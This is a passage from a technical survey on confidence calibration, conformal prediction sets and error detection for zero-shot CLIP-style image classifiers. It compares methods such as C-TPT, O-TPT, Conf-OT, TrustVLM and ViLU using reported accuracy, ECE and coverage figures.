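Among templates within 3% of the best accuracy on a dataset, the correlation between spread and ECE averaged −0.76 for ViT-B/16 and −0.70 for ResNet-50. C-TPT therefore adds spread to TPT's objective, choosing the prompt step that lowers the entropy minus 50 times the spread. Average ECE on the eleven datasets fell from TPT's 11.6% to 5.13%, and accuracy stayed at 64.8%. This removed most of the ECE that TPT had added, but untuned CLIP's ECE was still lower, at 4.43%. On satellite images, C-TPT's ECE was still 13.2%.

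Spreading the texts could increase confidence rather than reduce it. The difference between an image's similarities to two texts can never exceed the distance between those texts, so moving them apart leaves room for larger logit gaps and therefore higher confidence. Han and Hwang acknowledge this risk but argue that C-TPT helps because it also brings some of the runner-up classes closer to the image, which offsets TPT's push towards the top-scoring class. They also found good calibration without a wide spread, so spread can't be the whole explanation.

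The optimiser may partly explain why these repairs reduce overconfidence. TPT takes a single step with AdamW, whose first step is about the same size however steep the loss is. Adding a heavily weighted second objective can't make that step longer, so it mostly turns the step away from lower entropy. Almost any such objective might then hold confidence down to some degree. Han and Hwang's histograms are consistent with this, since their own repair kept confidence closer to that of untuned CLIP than the other repairs did, and it helped most where TPT had added the most overconfidence.

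### Orthogonal texts and other variants

A large average distance from the midpoint doesn't guarantee that every pair of classes is well separated. "Wolf" and "fox" could sit almost on top of each other on one side, with "truck" and "van" together on the other, and the spread would still be large. Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, therefore penalise each pair of texts that points in similar directions. If $E$ is a table with one class embedding per row, then $EE^T$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair, and the new loss is

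$$L_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda\,\lVert EE^T - I \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{TPT}}$ is the entropy loss, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only if all the text embeddings are at right angles to each other.

In a test on 102 kinds of flower, Sharifdeen and colleagues split the images by how similar the class texts had become after TPT. TPT's ECE was about 16% in the half with more similar texts and 9% in the other half. O-TPT reduced these to 4.75% and 3.80%, and C-TPT to 6.04% and 4.27%. Over all eleven datasets, O-TPT averaged an ECE of 4.23%, slightly better than untuned CLIP, but it lost about half of TPT's accuracy gain, with accuracy falling to 64.4%.

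The class texts can't always all be at right angles to one another. ViT-B/16 represents each text as 512 numbers, so at most 512 texts can be, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A-TPT instead makes the smallest angle between any two class texts as large as it can. Han and Hwang noticed that a single one of the 512 numbers had an outsized effect on predictions, so D-TPT adds a penalty that evens out the values within each text embedding. In their runs, D-TPT had an average ECE of 4.18%, against 4.25% for untuned CLIP. In 2026, Jang, Jeon and colleagues started the tuning from a prompt in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the prompt affect the loss less.

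### Replacing entropy minimisation

All these repairs keep the entropy loss and add something to counter it. Choi and colleagues removed the entropy loss instead. They also point out that TPT adjusts the average prediction over the altered copies, although the user receives the prediction for the original image. After ordinary TPT, the two predicted classes differed for 20.9% of images.

Their loss compares the two directly. If $q$ is the average prediction over the copies and $p$ the prediction for the original, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

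$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the model's prediction for the original image matches its average prediction for the copies. If the two match and give "wolf" a probability of 60%, raising both to 99% doesn't lower this loss, but it would lower the loss under entropy minimisation. If the predictions for the copies disagree, their average is spread over several classes, and matching it lowers the model's confidence on the original.

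Before averaging, the method also divides the logits of each copy by a temperature that depends on its confidence $\alpha$:

$$T = 10 - 9.9\,\alpha$$

The temperature equals 1 at a confidence of about 91%. Confidence rises for copies above that level and falls for copies below it. With two classes, a confidence of 70% drops to about 57%, while one of 95% rises to more than 99%.

The table compares the methods on ten of the eleven datasets, without ImageNet. All figures are percentages for ViT-B/16.

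| Method | Average accuracy | Average ECE | ECE on satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 63.4 | 4.67 | 7.40 |
| TPT | 64.6 | 11.67 | 21.5 |
| C-TPT | 64.5 | 5.32 | 13.2 |
| O-TPT | 64.1 | 4.46 | 12.98 |
| Choi and colleagues | 65.7 | 3.65 | 9.56 |

The new loss has the best averages for both accuracy and calibration. It also separates right from wrong predictions better than TPT does. On the texture photographs, its average confidence was 73% for right predictions and 36% for wrong ones, compared with 61% for wrong ones under entropy minimisation. On four harder variants of ImageNet, the new loss had an average ECE of 3.55%, against 5.04% for untuned CLIP and 12.0% for TPT.

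But on satellite images, every tuned version in the table is worse calibrated than untuned CLIP. The temperature rule suggests one way this can happen. If CLIP assigns most of the cropped copies to the same wrong class with 95% confidence, the method pushes its prediction for the original image even harder towards that class. The copies share the original's content, so when CLIP misreads an unfamiliar kind of image, it may well misread the copies in the same way.

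The satellite result also depends on the starting prompt. When Yoon and colleagues averaged the logits from four similar prompts, C-TPT had an ECE of 5.49% on satellite images, slightly better than untuned CLIP's 6.01% with the same prompts. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 48.7%. A user could try several starting prompts, but would need labels to tell whether any of them gave a similar improvement.

### Whether the repairs restore the ranking

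A user who always reviews the least confident 20% of images needs only the order of the confidence scores, not their exact values. Han and Hwang measured the quality of this ordering with selective risk averaged over all answer rates. This average is lower when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it also falls when accuracy rises.

On the eleven datasets, this average was 18.4% for untuned CLIP and 18.6% for TPT. TPT had more right answers, so its confidence must have become a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. C-TPT and O-TPT did no better, at about 18.7% each, although their ECEs were less than half of TPT's. Only D-TPT, at 18.2%, improved on untuned CLIP.

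On satellite images, the figure was 35.5% for untuned CLIP, 37.6% for TPT, 39.4% for C-TPT and 39.7% for O-TPT. C-TPT and O-TPT both lowered TPT's ECE but made its ranking worse. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, they improved the ranking on satellite images, lowering the figure from about 63% to 59%. A better ECE is therefore not evidence that the right images will reach the reviewer.

### Are these methods really label-free?

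None of these methods needs labels from the user's task while it runs, but each has a setting that someone had to choose, usually the weight on the added penalty.

Yoon and colleagues chose C-TPT's weight of 50 by plotting accuracy, ECE and spread for different weights on the validation sets of several datasets. Calculating accuracy and ECE requires labels. They argue that 50 should suit new tasks because the curves levelled off near that weight on every dataset they tried. But they used 20 for the four ImageNet variants, without giving a reason. Sharifdeen and colleagues used a weight of 18 for most datasets and 2 for the ImageNet variants, and didn't explain either choice. A user with a new kind of image therefore can't tell whether to use 18 or 2.

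Han and Hwang used a weight of 100,000 for all datasets and both encoders. They don't explain the number, but users don't have to choose one. Choi and colleagues don't say why their temperatures run from 0.1 to 10, although their results depend heavily on that range. Removing the temperatures raised the average ECE of their loss from 3.65% to 6.18%, which is worse than CLIP without adaptation.

These methods are "label-free" in roughly the same sense as a temperature borrowed from ImageNet, because the user needs no labels but researchers used labelled data to choose the setting. This can work well if the setting transfers to the user's data. There is little evidence that it does, however, because these methods were all developed and compared on nearly the same datasets, and repeated comparison tends to favour settings that happen to suit those datasets.

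Yoon and colleagues also compared C-TPT with ordinary TPT corrected by temperature scaling, using a temperature fitted to TPT's outputs on labelled ImageNet images. C-TPT had the lower average ECE. For a user who wants dependable confidence, a more natural comparison is with untuned CLIP, using a temperature fitted to about fifty of their own images. C-TPT gives about one more right answer per hundred images than untuned CLIP, but its calibration is slightly worse, so it is a poor choice for someone who relies on a threshold. The loss from Choi and colleagues gives about two more right answers per hundred and a lower average ECE, so it looks more worthwhile, provided the user first checks it on labelled examples.

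### Tuning with labels

Training with labels avoids the basic flaw in entropy minimisation, which rewards confidence even when the prediction is wrong. Methods such as CoOp tune the prompt on labelled images using the same penalty as temperature scaling, $-\log p$ for the true class, which lowers the model's confidence in wrong answers.

That push comes only from the labelled images. CoOp typically uses 16 images per class, and if the tuned model gets nearly all of them right, few errors remain to hold its confidence down. The labels also provide no information about other classes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* that prompt-tuned CLIP becomes overconfident on classes far from those it was tuned on. This fits the earlier result that CoOp's average ECE rose to 12.45% on classes outside its tuning data.

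The effect can be milder when the tuning data are broad. Han and Hwang tested a published CoOp prompt on the same eleven datasets. Its average ECE was 5.20%, compared with 4.25% for "a photo of a", and it was slightly less accurate. Running TPT from the CoOp prompt raised the ECE to 18.6%, whereas TPT reached 11.4% from the ordinary prompt. C-TPT and D-TPT lowered it to 9.95% and 6.96%, both still above the CoOp prompt's own ECE. A user who combines the two kinds of tuning can therefore end up with worse-calibrated confidence than either would give alone.

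Anyone with a few hundred labelled images should keep some of them out of the tuning. A prompt will look more accurate on the images it was tuned on than on new ones, and those images can no longer be used to check how far to trust the model's confidence.

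## Prediction sets for zero-shot classifiers under distribution shift

Labelled images that a user keeps out of tuning can be used for conformal prediction as well as for checking a model's confidence. Conformal prediction uses them to set a rule for returning several labels at once, such as "wolf or fox", with a guarantee about how often the true label will be among them. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence or an accurate model, but it depends on where the labelled images come from, and a user who takes them from a public dataset loses it.

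### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a user has a random sample of 19 labelled photographs from their own collection and wants the returned set to contain the true label 90% of the time. The usual method for a ready-made model, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the 19 calibration photographs and score each one as 1 minus the probability of its true label.
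2. Sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.88.
3. For each new photograph, return every label with a score of at most 0.88, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.12.

If CLIP gives a new photograph 60% for "wolf", 25% for "fox", 13% for "coyote" and 2% for "dog", the set contains the first three.

With $n$ labelled examples and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

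$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input $X$ with true label $Y$, the returned set $C(X)$ then satisfies

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The share of inputs whose set contains the true label is the set coverage. (Conformal prediction papers also call this coverage.)

The proof follows from ranking the new photograph's true-label score with the 19 calibration scores, from lowest to highest. If nothing distinguishes the new photograph from the calibration photographs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The set contains the true label whenever that score is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

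The condition, called exchangeability, is that the calibration examples and the new ones, taken together, are equally likely to appear in any order. Random samples from one collection meet it, but it fails when a classifier is calibrated on photographs and then used on sketches.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, so the coverage guarantee holds even for a poor one. If a model makes many confident mistakes, the true labels of those images get tiny probabilities and high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger.

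The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples and over all inputs, though. For any one calibration sample, the true coverage will usually lie between 74% and 99% with 19 labels, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000. Coverage can also vary across inputs, so wolves could get 99% and coyotes 40%.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) can even this out somewhat by using a different score, which is the sum of a label's probability and those of all more likely labels. In the example above, "wolf" scores 0.60, "fox" 0.85, "coyote" 0.98 and "dog" 1.00. APS tends to return longer lists than the simple score, but with smaller differences in set coverage between classes.

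### Turning a set into a decision

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, describe a decision rule with three outcomes. If the prediction set has one label, the system returns it. If the set has several, the system returns the list, and a person can choose from it. If the set is empty, the system defers. The system also defers, before building any set, when a separate check finds too little support for the image in the calibration data. Someone who needs single answers can more simply accept one-label sets and defer the rest.

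The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those one-label sets alone. Suppose 60 of 100 images get one label, which is right for 51 of them, and the other 40 get longer lists, 39 of which contain the true label. Set coverage is 90%, but the selective risk is 15%. At the earlier costs of 1 per review and 20 per error, accepting the 60 answers costs 180, while reviewing them costs 60. A user who acts on one-label sets therefore has to measure their error rate separately.

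### Conf-OT and the labels that set the threshold

Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, tested split conformal prediction on 15 image datasets. They used half of each test set for calibration and the other half for testing, so exchangeability held. Average coverage for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP was 90%, as the theory requires. List length varied widely, as the table shows for the simple score. The last column gives the result with Conf-OT, their method for shortening the lists.

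| Task | Classes | Accuracy (%) | Labels per set | Labels per set with Conf-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 37 | 88.9 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Satellite images | 10 | 48.2 | 4.13 | 2.98 |
| Textures | 47 | 43.6 | 10.88 | 9.01 |
| Types of aircraft | 100 | 24.4 | 17.94 | 13.81 |

(An average set size below 1 means that some sets are empty.) The guarantee also held on ImageNet sketches, where a smaller version of CLIP was right only 42% of the time. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues still measured 90% coverage when the calibration labels came from the sketches themselves, but reaching it took an average of 24 labels per set with the simple score and 50 with APS.

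Tuning the model on the calibration labels could shorten the lists, but it would also make the threshold too low for new images. A tuned model does better on the images it was tuned on than on new ones, so the scores used to set the threshold would be too low. If tuning lowered the threshold in the example from 0.88 to 0.30, the model would return only labels with a probability of at least 0.70, and would miss the true label far more than 10% of the time. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tried this on the aircraft and texture datasets, set coverage missed its target. A user could tune on a separate set of labels, but the researchers point out that getting extra labels may be unrealistic in cases such as a rare disease.

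Conf-OT instead adjusts the calibration images and the new images together, without using the label of any individual image. It starts from a table $S$ of CLIP's logits, with a row for each class and a column for each of the $N$ calibration and $M$ new images. It then looks for a table of weights $Q$ that puts as much weight as possible on high logits:

$$\max_Q \sum_{c,i} Q_{ci}\,S_{ci}$$

Every image must have the same total weight, $1/(N+M)$, and the total weight of each class must equal its share of the calibration labels. This is an optimal transport problem, which involves moving quantities between fixed supplies and fixed demands at the best total value. Conf-OT adds a term that keeps the weights from becoming too extreme and solves the problem by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, three times.

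The rescaling corrects a model that overuses some classes. Suppose half the calibration labels are "wolf" and half are "fox", but CLIP gives "wolf" an average probability of 70% across all the images. Conf-OT multiplies the wolf row by 0.5/0.7 and the fox row by 0.5/0.3. After normalization, a photograph that had 60% for "wolf" and 40% for "fox" has 39% and 61%. The same correction would make predictions worse if the new images really contained more wolves than the calibration sample.

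After the rescaling, split conformal prediction runs as before on the adjusted probabilities. Average accuracy over the 15 datasets rose from 63.8% to 66.7%, the prediction sets shrank by about 20%, and their coverage stayed at 90%. The rescaling added about a second for all of ImageNet and worked nearly as well with new images processed in batches of eight.

The calibration images still have a special role, because only their labels determine the class shares, but the effect on set coverage was too small to see in these tests. Assuming equal class shares avoids the problem but lost most of the gain with the simple score. Sets averaged 5.3 labels, compared with 4.4 when the calibration labels determined the shares and 5.5 without Conf-OT.

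### A threshold borrowed from ImageNet

Conf-OT needs labels from the user's own task to set its threshold. A user without labels might calibrate on ImageNet instead, as they could to set a temperature. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested this with three models with image encoders of the same size: OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and SigLIP. They set thresholds for 90% set coverage on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of images. The table gives overall set coverage with APS, in percent.

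| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet photographs | 88.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Sketches | 86.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 90.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 81.7 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

Except in the last row, these averages are reasonable for a method whose guarantee no longer applies. They broadly agree with *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024), which reports 93% coverage for CLIP with APS on the renditions. The simple score did worse in Sharma and Dutta's tests, with coverage of only 77% to 84% on sketches.

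Changing the list of classes is another kind of shift. Sharma and Dutta set thresholds with 250 classes and then expanded the list to 1,000. The added classes took some of the probability from the true label, as "coyote" did in the earlier example. Coverage with the simple score fell from 90% to about 79%. With APS it fell by less than 4 points, because most of the added labels ranked below the true one and didn't affect its score.

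APS needs probabilities that add up to 1, but SigLIP's sigmoid scores don't. When applied directly to these scores, APS returned an average of 940 of the 1,000 labels for each sketch. Putting SigLIP's logits through a softmax first reduced the average to about 9, compared with 14 for OpenCLIP and 27 for CLIP.

### Classes that the sets miss

Overall, the prediction sets contained the true label for 86% of the sketches, but this rate varied widely between classes. For 10% to 12% of the classes, depending on the model, the sets contained the true label less than 70% of the time. For the worst class they never contained it, so a reviewer choosing from the sets would get every image of that class wrong.

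Some of this spread could be luck. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images per class, so a class with a true set coverage of 90% will often have a measured coverage of 86% or 94%, and the lowest of 1,000 such classes will be much lower. Sharma and Dutta therefore simulated a predictor with exactly 90% set coverage on every class. They drew 50 random successes or failures per class, recorded the lowest class's coverage, and repeated this 10,000 times. The lowest class fell below about 70% in only 2.5% of the simulations, while 100 to 120 classes fell below that level in the real data.

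The simulation assumes 90% set coverage for every class, although overall coverage on sketches was only 86%. Even if every class had a true coverage of 86%, only about one in 1,000 would measure below 70% by chance.

Average coverage, the share of images whose prediction set contains the true label, looks acceptable because it is high for images that the models classify correctly. It was 97% to 99% for those images, but only 65% to 75% for the ones they got wrong. CLIP classified 48% of the sketches correctly, so coverage of about 98% on those and 75% on the rest is enough to produce its overall 86%. Correct predictions do almost nothing to raise coverage for a class that CLIP rarely recognises. In the worst classes, the true label typically ranked between fifth and ninth.

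Coverage can be far below the target for some classes even without distribution shift. On photographs of 196 car models, with calibration on the same dataset, CLIP's prediction sets included the correct class for 90% of images overall but only 18% in the worst class. This did not violate the guarantee, which applies only to average coverage. On photographs of food, where the classifiers were about equally accurate on every class, Sharma and Dutta found almost no such gap.

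### Why the source data give no warning

Results on ImageNet photographs are a poor guide to which classes will have low set coverage on sketches. Sharma and Dutta compared how classes ranked on set coverage for sketches with how they ranked on other measures. The correlation was about 0.7 for accuracy on the sketches, but only between 0.06 and 0.19 for the measures available from ImageNet photographs (accuracy, set coverage, confidence and the probability of the true label). CLIP may recognise a class easily in photographs but not in line drawings, so a user can't rely on the photograph results to decide which predictions to send to a reviewer.

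Unlabelled sketches don't solve the problem either. Set coverage for "wolf" is measured on images that really show wolves, but without labels a user can find only the images that the model calls wolves. If the model calls most wolves foxes, its predictions don't distinguish those wolves from real foxes. Methods for estimating accuracy without labels would help only if they worked class by class. Sharma and Dutta tested each ImageNet measure separately, so some combination of them might still predict the weak classes. Comparing several models would help only partly at best, since the three models shared only about 30% of their worst classes.

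### Attempts to repair the weak classes

The table shows what several repairs achieved for CLIP on the sketches.

| Method | Overall set coverage (%) | Worst class (%) | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from ImageNet | 86 | 0 | 27 |
| A threshold per class from ImageNet | 87 | 0 | 45 |
| Conf-OT on unlabelled sketches | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| One threshold from ImageNet, 99.9% target | 99.8 | 31 | 453 |
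| A threshold per class from labelled sketches | 91 | 75 | 39 |

When prediction sets cover some classes less often than others, the standard remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. On ImageNet photographs, this raised coverage for the worst class from about 20% to more than 50%. It failed on sketches because the classes needed different thresholds there. The thresholds from photographs had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 with those that would have worked on sketches, and about 55% of classes needed a looser one.

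Conf-OT restored average coverage, and for CLIP it roughly halved the mean shortfall per class, from 6.8 points to 3.7. The worst class stayed at zero, and no setting that Sharma and Dutta tried lifted it above 2%. Conf-OT is designed to use calibration labels from the new task, so this test goes beyond its intended use. Even so, it gave the best result in the audit for someone who needs dependable average coverage and has only unlabelled images.

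Using the model's own predictions as labels for the sketches made coverage much worse, at 61% to 71% overall, because the predictions were wrong on the classes whose thresholds most needed correcting. Larger models were more accurate but had about as many classes with low coverage. The most accurate model in the audit classified 73% of the sketches correctly, yet coverage was still below 70% for 11% of classes.

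Raising the target to 99.9% helped the worst class a little, but it produced lists of 453 labels out of 1,000, which are too long to be useful.

Only labels from the sketches themselves raised coverage for the worst class to 75%. That is above the 70% floor from the simulation, so chance could account for the remaining gap to the 90% target. At that target, a class needs at least nine labeled examples to get a usable threshold, or 9,000 for 1,000 classes. With five examples, the threshold would be the sixth smallest of five scores, which doesn't exist, so the class has to go into every set. Even with 15 labeled examples per class, coverage for the worst class reached only 50% to 55%.

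A user who needs 90% coverage only on average can get it with far fewer labels. Labeling a few hundred randomly sampled new images restores exchangeability for a single threshold, regardless of the number of classes, and will usually bring set coverage within 3 or 4 percentage points of the target.

For medical images, Akhtar and Tanveer tried to protect weak classes without using labels from the new hospital. They set thresholds on one collection of skin images and tested them on another with seven possible diagnoses. One existing method weights calibration images by their similarity to the new image. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach for improving coverage within classes. With a medical CLIP-type model, this weighting method produced sets that included the correct diagnosis for 96% of images overall but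 only 77% of images of actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin lesion, even though the sets contained an average of six of the seven diagnoses.

Akhtar and Tanveer's own method looks for classes with low set coverage on held-out images from the original collection and gives those classes looser thresholds. This raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97%, which suggests that source data can sometimes reveal a weak class. But the sets averaged 6.3 diagnoses, and the system deferred 20% of the images. On a third collection, of clinical photographs with five diagnoses, the sets contained nearly all five. Akhtar and Tanveer accept that thresholds can't distinguish diseases that the model's embeddings don't separate.

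### Deferring the long lists

Large prediction sets can still be useful as a reason to defer. Sharma and Dutta kept only the sketches whose sets had at most five labels, which left 47% of the images for CLIP and 74% for SigLIP. Set coverage on these images was 88% and 90%, close to the original target, and running Conf-OT first raised it to 91% and 92%. This measured coverage is not guaranteed, because selecting images by set size breaks exchangeability again.

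The figures apply when a person chooses from each short list. They are much too favourable for a user who takes the most likely label, which was right for only 69% of the retained images with CLIP and 77% with SigLIP. Accepting only one-label sets gave about 90% accuracy, and 18% to 41% of the sketches had such sets. That accuracy is high enough to skip review if an error costs five times as much as a review, but not if it costs twenty times as much.

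Deferring the same share of images by confidence alone worked about as well, with slightly higher accuracy on the images retained. The sets add little for a user who only wants to know which images to defer, and are mainly useful when a reviewer can work from the list of labels. But even a long list can omit the true label. Sets with more than 100 labels contained it only 59% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

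Deferral also doesn't reliably catch images from the weak classes. Such an image may get a short list of wrong labels that falls within the size limit, while images from other classes, or other groups of inputs, go to the reviewer far more often than necessary.

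## Choosing which predictions a person should check

A reviewer who has time to check 200 of every 1,000 predictions should get the 200 most likely to be wrong. Selecting them depends on how the confidence scores rank the predictions, not on how well calibrated the scores are. Researchers call telling wrong predictions from right ones misclassification detection. The methods that do it best learn from labelled images of the user's own task, and they lose much of their advantage when the labels come from somewhere else.

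### Measuring how well a score finds errors

Misclassification detection is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution detection, the task of finding images that belong to none of the classes. If the classes are "wolf" and "fox", a photo of a toaster is out of distribution, while a photo of a fox labelled "wolf" is a misclassification.

A score that is good at one task can be bad at the other. The maximum logit score, for example, uses only the logit of the winning class. It would flag the toaster, whose best logit was only 18. But an image with logits of 28 for "wolf" and 27.9 for "fox" would get a high score even though the two classes are nearly tied. Dong and colleagues compared scores on ten datasets using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. On average, maximum logit ranked a right prediction above a wrong one 65% of the time (its AUROC), compared with 82% for ordinary softmax confidence.

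A second common measure, FPR95, is the share of wrong predictions that the user accepts at the threshold where they accept 95% of the right ones. A perfect score has an FPR95 of 0%, and a random one has 95%.

On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, CLIP was right 42.1% of the time, and its softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 80.65%, meaning that a threshold that accepts 95% of the right predictions also accepts 80.65% of the wrong ones. At those rates, CLIP would get 421 of 1,000 images right and 579 wrong. The threshold would accept 400 of the right predictions and 467 of the wrong ones, so only 46% of the accepted predictions would be right. A reviewer would check the other 133 images, and the accepted set would be only 4 points more accurate than CLIP's predictions overall.

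### Comparing an image with stored examples

Dong and colleagues' own method, TrustVLM, checks each prediction against pictures of the predicted class. It works in three steps:

1. Embed a few labelled images of each class (16 by default) with an image encoder and average the embeddings. The average is the class's prototype.
2. Classify the new image with CLIP as usual and record the softmax confidence.
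3. Compute the cosine similarity between the new image and the prototype of the predicted class, and add it to the confidence.

Suppose CLIP labels a fox "wolf" with a confidence of 0.95, and the fox's similarity to the wolf prototype is 0.60. A real wolf gets a confidence of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.80. If predictions were ranked by confidence alone, the wolf would go to the reviewer first. Adding the two scores gives 1.55 for the fox and 1.65 for the wolf, so the fox goes first instead. The total isn't a probability, so a user can't compare it with a threshold calculated from the costs of errors and reviews.

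The comparison helps because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the embedding space, and two classes can be easier to tell apart by comparing images with other images than by comparing images with texts. In one example from the paper, the similarity gap between "dog" and "seaplane" was 0.13 for image-text comparisons and 0.29 for image-image comparisons.

With DINOv2, a separate encoder trained without text, the image comparison alone had an average AUROC of 77% over the ten datasets, lower than the softmax confidence. Adding the two scores gave 87%.

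The table shows what FPR95 means for 1,000 images. The fourth row is for a version of TrustVLM that trains the prototypes and also uses them to choose the class.

| Task and method | Accuracy (%) | FPR95 (%) | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Accepted set right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, softmax confidence | 42.1 | 80.7 | 400 | 467 | 46 |
| Satellite images, TrustVLM with CLIP's encoder | 42.1 | 55.7 | 400 | 323 | 55 |
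| Satellite images, TrustVLM with DINOv2 | 42.1 | 53.5 | 400 | 310 | 56 |
| Satellite images, trained prototypes choose the class | 85.7 | 72.5 | 814 | 104 | 89 |
| Cats and dogs, softmax confidence | 88.2 | 52.2 | 838 | 61 | 93 |

TrustVLM with CLIP's own encoder keeps 144 more errors out of the accepted set than softmax confidence does, but only 55% of the accepted predictions are right, which is too few to act on. If an error costs five times as much as a review, accepting these predictions still costs nearly twice as much as reviewing every image. A stricter threshold would do better, although selective risk averaged over all answer rates fell only from 36% to 32%.

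FPR95 is also a poor way to compare methods with different accuracy. The trained prototypes have a much worse FPR95 than plain TrustVLM, but 89% of the accepted predictions are correct because there are far fewer errors to begin with. If the labels for TrustVLM are available, it therefore makes sense to try using them to improve the predictions first. When classifying types of aircraft, though, prototypes raised accuracy only from 24% to 25%.

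TrustVLM needs no training in its basic form, but it does need labelled images. At sixteen per class, that means 160 labels for the ten classes of satellite image and 16,000 for ImageNet. Fewer may be enough, since TrustVLM beat softmax confidence with one labelled image per class, and the gains levelled off above four.

A user without any labels could build prototypes from a public dataset with the same classes. When Dong and colleagues tried this with ImageNet photographs, FPR95 on sketches fell from 70% to 66%. Prototypes made from sketches lowered it to 59%. On the deliberately difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, the ImageNet prototypes made almost no difference.

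### Learning to predict failures

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim et al., 2025) trains a small network to predict whether CLIP has made a mistake. The network learns from images with known labels, which show whether each of CLIP's zero-shot predictions was right or wrong.

The network takes the embedding of the image, the embedding of the predicted class's text, and a weighted mixture of the texts of all the candidate classes. It learns how much weight to give each text for a given image. The mixture provides information about the alternatives, which matters because "Siberian husky" is more likely to be correct when "American Eskimo dog" isn't on the list. The number of classes can change without changing the network.

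Mistakes are rarer than right answers on most tasks, so the training loss gives them a weight of

$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

where the two counts come from the current batch of training images. This affects how to read the output. Suppose 90% of predictions are right, so $w$ is about 2.3, and the network can't tell one image from another. The output that minimises the loss is then about 0.20, although the true chance of an error is 0.10. Lafon and colleagues describe their scores as well calibrated because most lie near 0 or 1, but that pattern shows only that the network separates the two groups. A user would still have to calibrate the scores before treating them as probabilities.

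ViLU had the best AUROC and FPR95 on all 13 datasets tested with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Its average FPR95 was about 30%, compared with 71% for CLIP's ordinary confidence. For classifying types of flower, FPR95 fell from 68% to 5%.

Both scores tended to be less reliable on tasks where CLIP was less accurate. CLIP was right on 36% of the satellite images, and its confidence had an AUROC of only 64%. BayesVLM, which estimates the uncertainty in CLIP's embeddings, reached 74%. On CIFAR-10, an easy task, the AUROCs were 90% and 93%. Aircraft types were an exception, since CLIP was right only 18% of the time but its confidence had an AUROC of 76%. The figures from Dong and colleagues show the same overall tendency, so the scores tend to be least reliable on difficult tasks, where users have the most errors to find.

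Temperature scaling doesn't change this. It moved the average AUROC only from 81.8% to 82.0% and slightly lowered it on satellite images.

ViLU's best results depend on labels from each task. On ImageNet, it needed 2.5% of the available training data to beat CLIP's confidence, or about 32,000 images if that percentage refers to the full training set. Someone with that many labels could train an ordinary classifier instead and might not need zero-shot predictions.

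Lafon and colleagues also tested a version that needs no labels from the user. They trained ViLU on CC12M, about 12 million captioned images from the web, counting a failure whenever an image was matched with the wrong caption. They then applied it unchanged to 12 classification datasets. They report that it beat CLIP's confidence on all of them, but their figures show a worse FPR95 on four. On car models, FPR95 rose from 73% to 84%. Average FPR95 fell only from 70.5% to 68.6%, and nearly all of that drop came from one dataset of everyday objects. For a user without labels, this version is hardly better than the confidence CLIP already provides.

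### Does calibration make errors harder to find?

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* that standard calibration is the wrong goal for finding errors because it inherently limits how well confidence can separate right predictions from wrong ones.

Their argument starts from the reliability curve $f(s)$, which gives the accuracy of predictions with confidence $s$. If $w(s)$ describes how many predictions have each confidence, the accuracy of the predictions above a threshold $r$ is

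$$\frac{\int_r^1 w(s)\,f(s)\,ds}{\int_r^1 w(s)\,ds}$$

With perfect calibration, $f(s) = s$, so the accuracy of the accepted set equals its average confidence. If that average is 0.85, 15% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Huang and colleagues prefer an S-shaped curve that is above the diagonal for confidences over 0.5 and below it for those under 0.5. With the setting they used for satellite images, predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right 96% of the time, and those with a confidence of 0.2 only 4% of the time. They prove that such a curve gives a more accurate accepted set than perfect calibration does at any threshold above 0.5.

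The proof assumes that $w(s)$ is the same for both curves, so it can compare two classifiers with different accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.6. It is right 70% of the time overall if it is calibrated, but about 85% of the time if it follows the S-shaped curve. No adjustment to the calibrated classifier's confidence could turn it into the other one.

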